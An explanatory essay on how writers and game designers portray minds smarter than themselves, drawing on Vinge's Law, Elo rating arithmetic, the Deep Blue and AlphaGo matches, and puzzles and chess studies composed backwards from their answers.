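# How authors and game designers portray minds smarter than themselves

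## Why a mind smarter than its author is hard to write

Fiction and games are full of minds that outthink the people who made them, such as the detective who works out a stranger's history from a sleeve, the criminal mastermind, the superintelligent computer and the program that commands the enemy army. Somebody of more ordinary ability has to invent each of their lines or moves. Writers, puzzle makers and game designers have many techniques for making a character or opponent appear more intelligent than its maker. In this report, a device is any such technique, and the judge is whoever assesses a mind from what they can observe, whether a reader, a player, an examiner or an AI model.

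Science-fiction writers met this difficulty early. Vernor Vinge, who later taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote "Bookworm, Run!" as a high-school senior in 1962, according to *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024). The story is about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise a mind's abilities. *Analog* printed it in 1966, and Vinge told the magazine *Strange Horizons* that it was the first story he sold in the United States. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, which would have followed the first amplified human. He once tried a similar story, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

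The second sentence of the letter implies that the failure had a cause other than a young writer's lack of skill. Vinge drew the practical lesson that a writer should keep the superman offstage, or show him as a child or in disguise. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in a wiki about making advanced AI safe, reproduces a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in which he drew a more general lesson. A straightforward extrapolation of technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss", he wrote, and any writer who imagines intelligences greater than our own faces the same problem. Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. In a later essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete effect of superhuman intelligence, as "an opaque wall across the future".

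### The law and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, restated the lesson as a rule known as Vinge's Law: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." The rule concerns realistic characters. Any author can write that the heroine is a genius, but it is harder to make her act like one.

The argument is that an author who can write a character's choices realistically must be at least as smart as the character. Each scene needs a particular action, such as a move in a game, a lie to an inspector, or a line of a proof, and the action is realistic only if a mind of the character's ability would choose it. The author therefore has to know what such a mind would choose in each new situation. But a person who knows this can make the same choices, and so already performs as well as the character.

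Outside fiction, the same reasoning leads to Vinge's Principle, the claim that you cannot exactly predict the actions of an agent smarter than you. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and play as well as it did. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that when Deep Blue's programmers made it better at chess than themselves, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

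*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. It defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, then supposes that a person can accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only perfect prediction, and is consistent with a person who makes just one mistake.

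### Measuring the chess version

"As well as Deep Blue" needs a scale, and chess has one. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 10/11, or about 0.91, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites two ratings near the top of the scale, from the Computer Chess Rating Lists for 19 April 2026: 3652 for the program Stockfish and 3444 for its rival Leela Chess Zero. With a lead of 208 points, Stockfish has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.52)), or about 0.77. Over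 a hundred games, that is about 77 points, many of them possibly from draws.

FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* says that the formula closely approximates the printed tables the international chess federation uses. The two differ when the rating gap is very large. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains that, under the federation's rules, a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 100% against a player rated 1900. The formula gives about 99%. A more serious limitation is that ratings only compare players within one pool of opponents.

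*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing whether learning to predict a strong player produces a strong player. The researchers took the positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move, and trained a neural network to predict those estimates. The network then played the move with the highest predicted value, without looking ahead. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were absent from the training data.

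The network's predictions were imperfect, though, and it played worse than the program it was predicting. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data rated 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 9 points in a hundred games against that version.

A smaller comparison in the same work shows that the rate of correct predictions is only loosely related to playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues used the same set of games to train two networks, one to predict the value of each move and the other to name Stockfish's chosen move directly. The first agreed with Stockfish's choice in 63.0% of test positions and the second in 56.7%, but the first was 492 Elo points stronger in play, enough to be expected to score about 94% of the points against the second. Presumably strength depends on how bad the wrong guesses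 are, since a near-best move does little harm but a blunder can lose the game. An author could likewise get most of a genius's decisions right and still get the important ones wrong.

### Where the argument stops

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, a condition people tend to drop when they repeat it. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive child can learn the best reply to every move. Nobody can play better than that, so the child can predict exactly what result a superintelligence would get, and also its moves, except when it has to choose between equally good squares. An author therefore couldn't use a game of tic-tac-toe between careful players to show that one of them is brilliant.

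The opposite kind of setting is usually called a rich domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to our intelligence to the extent that we cannot search it for all the best strategies, and that its known workings do not let us easily rule out some event or some goal. Chess meets the first condition, and the Deep Blue argument depends only on that. But the rules of chess place firm bounds on what can happen, so *logical game* counts chess played strictly by its rules as not rich. When two people play in a room, a player has more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists several, including annoying or drugging the opponent, bribing the referee and switching the pieces. Nearly all plots take place in settings with this kind of freedom, so the principle applies to them more strongly than to chess played strictly by its rules.

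One reader of Arbital's entry raised the good objection that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper. That person could also play chess as well as Deep Blue, so predicting its moves still implies being able to play as well. The objection does weaken the further inference that someone who plays as well must be as smart, because the skill would lie in the written procedure and the work would take an absurd amount of time. The principle is therefore best read as a limit on what a mind can predict with its own resources in the time available.

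Authors have more time to think than their characters do. Arbital cites the science-fiction writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would produce the stronger kind, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would yield any human insight. A patient author can write a merely faster mind honestly, but Vinge's Law is about the stronger kind.

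Some things about smarter minds can still be predicted, even if their exact behaviour cannot. Yampolskiy allows that better-than-random prediction remains possible and quotes two critics of Vinge who go further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected to be able to foresee some large features of a world run by superintelligence, for instance that it would colonise space outward in a sphere at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that its creators' values would largely determine what it built. Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. Both are predictions about outcomes. One can be sure of the result a stronger agent will achieve, meaning a person or system better at the task than the person making the prediction, while unsure of its next action. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. An author can use such predictions to plan the broad shape of a story,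 but not to write the dialogue.

### Producing, predicting, checking and ranking

Campbell's verdict and much of the discussion since conflate four abilities: producing an answer (solving the problem), predicting which answer a given mind will produce, checking an answer somebody else has found, and ranking the minds that give answers. Ability at one of these is a poor guide to ability at the others.

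Anyone who could predict a stronger player's moves exactly could play as well as that player, as the Deep Blue argument shows, but playing well does not enable someone to predict weaker players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves chess programs chose with the moves people made. The best match for any version of Leela was 46%, and no version of Stockfish did as well. One version of Leela matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A program can find better moves than all of these players and still fail to predict most of the moves they make.

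Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Vinge's Law does not rule out a weaker mind recognising a good answer. But how easy it is to check depends on the problem. A club player can follow a forced checkmate in three moves that they would never have found, but may see no merit in a quiet pawn move whose point emerges twenty moves later.

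It may be possible to rank minds without understanding their answers. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, so a clerk who doesn't know how the knight moves could establish that Stockfish is stronger than Leela. But the clerk needs honest results, and a novelist has none to work from because the novelist decides who wins.

An author has to produce a smarter mind's ideas, which is harder than the audience's task of judging them. The audience mostly checks what it can and ranks the characters accordingly. A question on a writers' forum, *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, describes the problem this creates for the author. A criminal mastermind devises a brilliant scheme that an ordinary inspector cannot even imagine. The questioner worries that the scheme can be no more ingenious than the author, and that if it falls short, readers will wonder how stupid the inspector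 must be to have missed it. The mastermind would then be unconvincing, because readers would see only as much ingenuity as the author put in.

If audiences always judged that accurately, no device could work, since every character would appear precisely as clever as the effort behind it. A device can succeed only where judging and producing come apart. Suppose a character glances at 8,051 and at once names 83 and 97. The reader can check the answer and is impressed, knowing how long it would take to find. The author began with 83 and 97 and multiplied. (Yudkowsky's own list of ways to cheat the law, all of them limited, includes choosing only puzzles that the character can solve.)

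We can therefore test every device by asking whether a lesser mind using it could look the same to this audience. With the 8,051 trick, a lesser mind could, as long as the person performing it also picks the number. If the judge picks the number and the performer has no calculator, a lesser mind can no longer keep up.

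## Showing the results and hiding the thinking

The 8,051 trick needs a problem whose answer the reader can check. Many fictional superminds instead work on problems such as how to bring down an empire, where the author has no answer and the reader couldn't check one. Authors often handle these problems by keeping the mind offstage and showing only what it achieves, much as Vinge advised. They then only have to invent an outcome, which is much easier than inventing the means to it.

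### A plan seen by its pawn

Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988) uses this device across its whole plot. Gurgeh, a brilliant human game player, lives in the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation run by Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond human ability. He travels to the Empire of Azad, where performance in an enormously complicated board game decides who becomes emperor. He enters the tournament as a foreign guest and improves with every round. In the final he is beating the emperor, who turns to violence and dies that night. A drone that has travelled with Gurgeh, posing as a harmless guide, then tells him that the Culture's covert service sent him there to bring the empire down.

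Banks never shows the planning. No scene has a Mind weigh Gurgeh against other candidates or work out why a defeat in a board game should topple a government. The reader follows Gurgeh, who understands little of his own role, and learns of the plan only once it has worked. If Banks had revealed the full plan in advance, readers could have looked for holes in it and might well have found some.

His later novel *Excession* (1996) does print the Minds' messages to one another. They are witty, suspicious and gossipy, like letters between clever diplomats, but they can be no cleverer than Banks himself. He could still have the Minds do things far beyond his own abilities. One ship turns out to have secretly built an enormous war fleet inside itself, and Banks didn't need to know how to build one to write that.

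Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* shows one machine's thinking and hides another's. Golem, a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war, lectures to scientists. Lem had to write the lectures, so Golem can be only as deep as Lem was. Its more advanced companion, Honest Annie, does not talk to people. Lem never had to write a lecture for Annie, so nothing on the page limits how intelligent readers can imagine it to be.

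In a novel, a lesser mind could easily look the same to these readers. If the covert service had sent Gurgeh as a cultural gesture and the empire had collapsed by luck, nearly every scene before the drone's explanation could have stayed the same. The drone could also have explained that losing was the plan if Gurgeh had lost in the second round.

An author can have the mind announce its goal beforehand, so that it can't claim afterward to have intended whatever happened. If three independent results are announced and each has a one in ten chance of happening by luck, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But the author still decides whether the announced results come about. The device therefore works only if readers treat invented results as they would real ones, and its strength depends on how much real results would prove.

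### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being sure of a result while unsure of the actions that bring it about. A thought experiment shows how someone can be both.

Suppose you watch Deep Blue play and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal option. You can be well calibrated without knowing much chess. If there are twenty legal moves and you give each one 5%, the moves you call 5% likely will happen about 5% of the time. Suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move by a lottery using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat a grandmaster and RandomBlue to lose to almost anyone.

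In principle, a forecast of every move is also a forecast of the result. Given similar forecasts for the opponent, you could multiply the probabilities along each possible game, then add the totals for the games that end in a win. If you finished that sum, you would have to give the two players the same chances or reject the 5% forecasts as plainly wrong for Deep Blue. There are far too many possible games for anyone to finish it, so your belief about the result has to come from Deep Blue's record and from knowing that it searches for moves that win. That belief can differ from the result your move forecasts imply only because you can't work out everything they imply.

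Deep Blue plays the move its search rates highest, so when it plays one you thought was poor, the move is probably better than you thought, and better than the one you would have recommended. If RandomBlue makes the same move, its random choice was a poor one, and you should expect the game to end sooner.

A spectator who can't judge the moves in a game can't tell a strong player from a weak one until the result comes in. A surprising move impresses this spectator only because of the player's earlier results. A novelist can roll dice for a character's decisions and then write that the character won, and readers who take the victory at face value will think the random decisions were clever.

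### What a run of wins proves

The Elo formula lets you calculate how much honest results prove. Suppose you lose five games in a row to a stranger, and ignore draws. Against an equal, you would lose each game with probability 1/2 and all five with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. Against someone rated 400 points above you, you would lose each game with probability 10/11 and all five with probability 0.62. The five losses are therefore about 20 times as likely if the stranger is rated 400 points above you as they are if the stranger is your equal.

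Against someone 800 points above you, the chance of losing all five is 0.95. That is only about 1.5 times 0.62, so the same five losses hardly help to decide between 400 and 800. Even a perfect opponent, certain to win every game, would be ahead of the 400-point opponent by only 1.6 to 1. Both would nearly always win, so wins can't do much to separate them. The number of straight losses needed for odds of 20 to 1 rises steeply:

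| Hypotheses compared | What each loss multiplies the odds by | Straight losses for about 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 above you, against your equal | 1.82 | 5 |
| 800 above you, against 400 above | 1.09 | 35 |
| 1,200 above you, against 800 above | 1.009 | 335 |

These ratios are only the weight of the evidence, and a person has to combine them with what they believed before. Someone who began by thinking their opponent was fifty times as likely to be their equal as to be 400 points stronger would still favour "equal" by 5 to 2 after five straight losses.

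To learn how strong a mind is, one needs to see it against opponents who have some chance of beating it. A club player rated 1600 would struggle to tell a program rated 3600, roughly Stockfish's level, from a human champion rated 2800. If the rating formula holds at such large gaps, the club player would need to lose about 3,000 games in a row to each before the odds reached 20 to 1. Five straight wins for the program over the champion would favour "800 points better" over "equal" by about 30 to 1.

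We can learn more about the size of a stronger player's lead from one loss than from a long string of wins. Google reported that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. If we apply the same formula to Go, that score is only twice as likely if AlphaGo was 400 points stronger than if the two were equal. It is also more than six times as likely with a lead of 400 points as with a lead of 800, since a player 800 points ahead would lose only one game in 101.

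Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was even weaker evidence. The score of 3½ to 2½ is the average result expected from a rating lead of about 58 points. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that even going into the last game, he had thought the match would most likely be drawn. That game lasted only nineteen moves because Kasparov made a well-known blunder in the opening. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) suggests that he played two standard moves in the wrong order. The 58-point estimate assumes that the games are independent and the players' strength is fixed, which doesn't fit a demoralised champion well.

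A result also doesn't show how it was reached. In the first game of an earlier match, in 1996, Deep Blue gave up a pawn, which programs of the time were usually reluctant to do. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could feel, and even smell, a new kind of intelligence across the table. He learned later that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. In a video game, an opponent may win because it can see through walls or takes fifty hits to kill, and the score would be the same if it had outthought the player.

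A result also doesn't reveal what a mind was aiming at. The rules of chess define winning, so we know Deep Blue's aim, but outside games an outcome may be a goal, a step towards one or a side effect. We can sometimes recognise skill without knowing its purpose. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could tell that somebody had designed it to carry electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. In *The Player of Games* the reader does learn the purpose, but only from a drone that has been deceiving Gurgeh for the whole journey.

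### Move 37

A single move that no onlooker can explain can also make a mind look superior. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, when AlphaGo placed a stone where experienced players would not have. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* reports that one commentator said he thought he was seeing an original move, and checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. According to DeepMind's data, the chance of a human playing that move was 1 in 10,000.

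AlphaGo won the game, and people now cite move 37 as a moment of machine creativity. The 1 in 10,000 odds of a human playing it show only that the move was unusual, and bad moves can be just as unusual. About 325 points on the board were still empty at move 37, and strong players would hardly ever choose most of them, so a program that picked an empty point at random would make a startling move on most of its turns. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has said that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing randomly, and that a move counts as creative only if it is also effective.

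AlphaGo had already shown that it was effective by beating the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and winning the first game against Lee. Viewers who knew this had reason to suspect that a baffling move was better than it looked, as they would with a move from Deep Blue in the thought experiment. Without that record, they could sensibly have guessed that move 37 was a blunder.

In the fourth game, Lee's move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, led to his only win. So both the winner and the loser of the match played moves this rare.

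### Deep Blue's 44th move

Nineteen years earlier, Deep Blue had made another baffling move, which Campbell attributed to a bug. On 3 May 1997, in the first game of the rematch with Kasparov, the machine was in a position it was going to lose in the long run. Campbell recalled in a radio report, Foo, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that it was working out the move that would hold off defeat the longest, then at the last second switched to a completely different one. He said the new move was random, and it was so bad that the team resigned right away.

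Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the machine's designers, gave a matching account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum debate involving the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, quotes the passages. Deep Blue was about to give check with a rook, which would have prolonged the game, but instead it moved the rook to a square that lost the game at once. The same bug, in the handling of the clock, had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game. Hsu wrote that a colleague finally fixed it that night. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) also cites Hsu but dates the repair to after game four; the quoted passage is probably more reliable.

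The statistician Nate Silver made the move famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). *Computers and Predictions* (2017) retells his account, in which Kasparov and his team spent the evening trying to understand the move. They found that the rook check Deep Blue had rejected led to checkmate in a little over twenty moves. Kasparov concluded that the machine had seen the mate coming and avoided it, and so could see twenty moves ahead. Silver argued that this belief haunted Kasparov in the second game, where he resigned in a position he could have drawn. In a later documentary, Silver said the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Friedel (2014) passed the line on to chess fans in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* and invited them to judge for themselves.

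Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the story ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. Kasparov later attacked Silver's version in his own book on the match, *Deep Thinking*. He wrote that he had dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when their position is lost, according to *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017). Campbell offered the link between the bug and the later resignation only as "my theory".

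The bug is well established, but its effect on Kasparov is a guess, and the other evidence mostly favours Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat described the match game by game soon after it ended and did not mention the 44th move. They described an exuberant Kasparov answering the audience's questions after the first game, though that was before any late-night analysis. The reasoning in Silver's story is also strained, because a machine trying to put off a distant checkmate would hardly choose a move that lost immediately. Friedel, who belonged to Kasparov's team, could presumably have confirmed the story but did not.

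The guess is not absurd, though, because at least one expert drew a similar conclusion from the same move. Hyatt at first doubted there had been a bug and suggested the strange rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find. Another forum member pointed out that this would imply an extremely deep search, which is what Kasparov's team had supposedly inferred. Hyatt accepted that the bug was real after seeing Hsu's account, but he still called its effect on Kasparov idle speculation.

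### The game Kasparov did misjudge

Kasparov admits to a closely related mistake in the second game, played the next day. He had set a trap by offering pawns or pieces that he expected any computer to take. Deep Blue declined the offer and made a quiet bishop move that shut down his counterplay. In a statement that Schaeffer and Plaat reproduce, Kasparov credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and hinted that a human might have been choosing its moves. He withdrew that suspicion twenty years later, according to *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017).

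Deep Blue found the bishop move, which Kasparov took for a sense of danger, through ordinary search. It spent about fifteen minutes on the move instead of its usual three. The machine's log, which Hyatt posted, shows that it ranked the greedy queen move first until it searched one level deeper and lowered that move's score. It then switched to the bishop move, which it scored at 37 against 32, presumably in hundredths of a pawn. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same switch within thirty seconds on hardware that was already old.

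A few moves later Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square. This allowed Kasparov to force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side can't escape. The drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue had searched. Kasparov didn't look for the draw and resigned. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for it against a human, who might have miscalculated, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". When Kasparov's team told him about the draw over lunch the next day, he thought for five minutes before agreeing that he had missed it.

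Kasparov later said, as quoted by Fry in *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, that his error was to assume that moves that were surprising for a computer were also objectively strong. The bishop move was strong because of the position on the board, but it was surprising because of what Kasparov believed about computers. Its strength did not guarantee that the king move seven turns later would be sound.

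### Depth or a fault

How much a baffling move should raise one's opinion of the machine that made it depends on how often such moves come from insight and how often they come from faults. Suppose that an engine working as its programmers intended plays a move this odd once in 1,000 turns, because it has seen something the onlookers missed. Suppose also that a fault occurs once in 1,000 turns, and that half of all faults produce a move this odd. These numbers are invented but reasonable.

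In a million turns there will be 1,000 faults, which produce 500 odd moves. In the other 999,000 turns the engine works properly and plays 999 odd moves. Seeing an odd move should therefore lower an onlooker's odds that the engine is working properly on that turn from 999:1 to about 2:1. The odd move is strong evidence of a fault, even though the engine is still more likely to be working properly.

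The answer depends on how common faults are. If they occur once in 100 turns, a million turns will contain 5,000 odd moves from faults and 990 from sound play, so an odd move is then about five times as likely to come from a fault. Deep Blue's team had been living with the clock bug for over a month, so they had good reason to assume a higher rate. Kasparov's team had no access to that history, so the two teams could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same rook move.

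The result of the game can help settle whether a move was deep or faulty. Suppose that in a level position an engine wins 90% of the time after a deep move and 30% of the time after a faulty one. A win then triples the odds that the move was deep, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. AlphaGo's win was evidence of this kind for move 37. Deep Blue's resignation was little evidence either way about its 44th move, because the machine was going to lose whatever it played.

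Onlookers can sometimes check a strange move by analysing the position with their own engine, as Hyatt did with the bishop move, but this takes skill or the right tools. Everyone else has to rely on the player's record, because a lesser mind can also produce a strange move, and in Deep Blue's case a clock bug did. A lesser mind can't produce the run of honest wins that makes such a move worth respecting.

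Readers of fiction have more reason than Kasparov had to assume that a strange act has deep reasoning behind it. Novelists seldom describe such an act at length unless it will matter later, so when a fictional supercomputer does something senseless, experienced readers think a simple malfunction very unlikely and wait to learn the reason. An author can exploit this by describing a senseless act with no explanation in mind and having the computer win later in the book.

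## Problems built backwards from their answers

Readers of a detective story expect to learn how the detective reached the answer, so the writer has to show reasoning that looks brilliant. Writers who are less clever than their detectives manage this by starting from the answer.

Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote some of the earliest detective stories, admitted that solving a mystery of his own making proved little. In "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", his amateur detective, Dupin, reasons his way to an unlikely killer. In a letter of 9 August 1846 (*Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*), Poe asked what ingenuity there was in unravelling a web that the author had woven "for the express purpose of unravelling". He wrote that people thought these tales more ingenious than they were "on account of their method and air of method", and that they confused Dupin's ingenuity with the writer's.

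People often asked Arthur Conan Doyle whether he knew the end of a Sherlock Holmes story before he started it. "Of course I do," he wrote in his memoirs, *Memories and Adventures* (1924). He first found the key idea, then hid it and stressed everything that could suggest a different explanation. Holmes would see through the false explanations and reach the true one by steps he could justify. Conan Doyle did not think this made him a detective, because grappling with a practical problem was quite different from being "allowed to solve it under your own conditions".

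Poe gave himself slightly too little credit, since constructing a problem takes some ingenuity too. Working backwards from the answer helps an author only to the extent that constructing the problem is easier than solving it, and that varies a lot from one problem to another.

### One multiplication against twenty-three divisions

To write the character who glances at 8,051 and names its factors, 83 and 97, the author needs one multiplication. A reader who looks for the factors by the obvious method, dividing by each prime number in turn, needs 23 divisions, because 83 is the 23rd prime. The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two ten-digit primes on paper takes a hundred single-digit products and some addition, but recovering them by the same obvious method takes more than 50 million divisions.

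It matters that 83 and 97 are prime. If the character had looked at 8,064 and announced 84 and 96, a reader could object that nothing in the problem singles out that pair, since 63 times 128 and 21 other pairs also work. A maker who starts from an answer knows that the problem has a solution, but still has to check that it has only one.

The maker may also misjudge how hard the problem is. Factoring 8,051 has a shortcut because the number equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors into a difference times a sum, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so anyone who spots the pattern gets 83 and 97 in seconds without searching. The shortcut is this quick because the two primes are close together. An author who picked them only because they were easy to multiply might never notice it.

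### A chess study composed from its mate

Chess composers routinely work backwards. An endgame study is an invented position, usually with few pieces, in which the solver must find the only way for White to win or draw. In *How to compose an endgame study*, Costeff (2025) teaches beginners to start with an attractive checkmate and repeatedly ask what the previous move was.

In his final position, the black king stands on h2, next to the queen Black has just gained on g1. (Letters give the column from White's left, and numbers give the row from White's side.) A white rook on h3 gives check, and a white bishop on f1 makes it checkmate by protecting the rook and covering the king's last free square.

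The first step back is to explain how the queen reached g1. If it had moved there from another square, Black would have blundered, and a study is unimpressive when the loser blunders. Black would have a good reason for the move if a pawn had just reached g1 and become a queen. But a pawn on g2 could instead capture the bishop on f1, become a queen there and win. Composers call a move that refutes the intended solution a cook. Costeff removes this one by moving the rook to the f-column, where it can recapture on f1.

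White's previous move must have been bishop to f1. If the bishop had already been there, White could have taken the pawn and won another way. Composers call a second winning move a dual and, like a cook, it ruins a study.

Costeff keeps proposing an earlier move, looking for cooks and duals, and shifting a piece to remove them. He first puts the white king in a corner because its position doesn't matter yet. It ends up on d5, so that White can still win if the black king goes to g4 or h4. The bishop has to start on b3 or a2, because from its earlier square, a4, it could win in a second way with a check on d7. The rook starts on g2, where the black king attacks it, so White has no time for a slower winning plan. Costeff stopped when he could find no earlier move without adding pieces.

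The solver sees a white king on d5, rook on g2 and bishop on b3, against a black king on h3 and a pawn on g4. The solution is

1.Rf2 g3 2.Rf3 Kh2 3.Bc4 g2 4.Bf1 g1=Q 5.Rh3 mate

White's fourth move puts the bishop on f1, where the pawn can take it and become a queen. A solver has to foresee this to see why the bishop makes a quiet move one turn earlier. The composer started with the bishop's move to f1 and worked backwards.

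Composers who work backwards from the same mate get different studies if they take back the moves in a different order or stop sooner. Richard Réti published a three-move version in a newspaper in 1923. Nikolai Kralin's five-move version won second prize in a Soviet competition forty years later.

A weak player can use this method to compose a problem that a stronger player finds hard, but the analysis has to be checked. Costeff tells beginners to use a program such as Stockfish. Without one, he says, a composer needs a rating of at least 2200 and will still waste a lot of time on mistakes in analysis.

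Friedel (2023), in *Composing chess problems*, describes composing a helpmate, a problem in which Black helps White deliver checkmate. He had no program to check it, since chess engines were no use for this. His first version had a neat five-move solution, and he thought of sending it for publication. Knowing that solution did not show him whether it was the only one, and after some hours of checking by hand he found others and had to start looking for a sound version.

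*How we can start composing* describes a shorter helpmate in which the composer, Crișan, placed the white king last. The white queen started on a1 and could reach each of its mating squares by two routes. Putting the king on a7, in the same column as the queen, blocked one of the two routes to each square. The king would have worked equally well on a5, but Crișan chose a7 because the final position looked better. A solver cannot tell from the finished problem that the king was placed last.

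### Planting the means of solution

Novelists also go back and rule out other solutions. Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters, as Arbital summarises it, lists three devices that let an author break Vinge's Law to a limited extent. The author can plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, choose only problems the character can solve, and declare that a plan that seems good will work. The character then appears to be coping with whatever problems happen to arise.

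One contributor to *How to write strategy and schemes beyond my real-life capabilities?*, a writers' forum discussion on Codidact, gives an example of planting from their own novel. A veteran soldier plans a battle on the spot in about sixty seconds, but the writer needed at least two weeks and a dozen revisions to devise the plan. The writer went back and added a natural barrier that was not in the first draft, so that the soldier could foresee the enemy trying to use it and could turn it into a trap. If the characters could simply retreat, the contributor suggests going back two chapters and putting a river behind them.

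The river serves the same purpose as Crișan's king on a7. Readers never see the draft without it, so they take the landscape as given and credit the soldier with finding the one plan that fits. A less intelligent soldier could seem just as clever to them, because the author set the problem and also gave the soldier the answer.

A problem built backwards from its answer can be an honest test when the person setting it and the person solving it are strangers. An examiner who can multiply but doesn't know how to factor large numbers can secretly pick two primes, give a candidate their product, and check the reply. A candidate who can't factor the product has no way to fake the answer. Like the novelist, the examiner knows the answer in advance, but here that lets a weaker person test a much stronger one.

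A planted problem differs from most problems in the world because the solver knows it has an answer. A chess player who reads "White to play and win" knows there is a win to look for, but might agree to a draw on reaching the same position in a tournament.

Conan Doyle noticed that his detective had similar help. He wrote in his memoirs that the unusual or dramatic features that bring a case to Holmes also make it much easier to solve, and that the hardest case is the one with "nothing to get hold of". He had heard of an American who set out on a Sunday evening walk with his family and went back into the house for something he had forgotten. They waited outside, but he never reappeared, and nobody ever found a clue to what had happened to him.

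An examiner can plant errors instead of answers. Suppose the examiner hides 20 errors in a long technical document, and a reviewer finds 16 of them, along with 40 errors that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewer found 80% of each, so there were 50 unplanted errors and 10 remain. But if the reviewer found only 40% of the unplanted errors, there were 100 and 60 remain, even though the score on the planted errors is the same.

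The test therefore works only as well as the planted errors match the real ones. Examiners can plant only errors they can think of. If the examiner is weaker than the people who wrote the document, the planted errors are probably easier to find than the ones those people missed, so the reviewer will look more thorough than they are.

### Choosing problems the character can solve

Another contributor to the Codidact discussion points out that an author can tailor the problem to the solution, and gives *Ender's Game* as an example. In Orson Scott Card's novel, a gifted boy trains for war in space, and his great insight is to think in three dimensions. The contributor suggests starting with that insight and then creating problems for which it is the right approach.

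In the Holmes stories, Conan Doyle built small problems backwards from their answers. He wrote that Holmes shows his powers through clever little deductions that often have nothing to do with the case but "impress the reader with a general sense of power". Conan Doyle could choose which visitors came to Baker Street and what mud they had on their boots, so readers never see the visitors about whom Holmes would have had nothing to say.

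Choosing problems that a solver is known to handle can badly mislead a judge. Suppose one solver can handle 95% of the problems in some field and another only 30%. If the judge draws ten problems at random, the first solver gets all ten right with probability 0.60 and the second with probability of about 6 in a million, so a perfect score favours the better solver by about 100,000 to 1. But if each solver's friend picks ten problems that solver is known to handle, both will get ten out of ten, and the score won't help the judge tell them apart. The judge has to know how the problems were chosen, and can't learn that from the answers.

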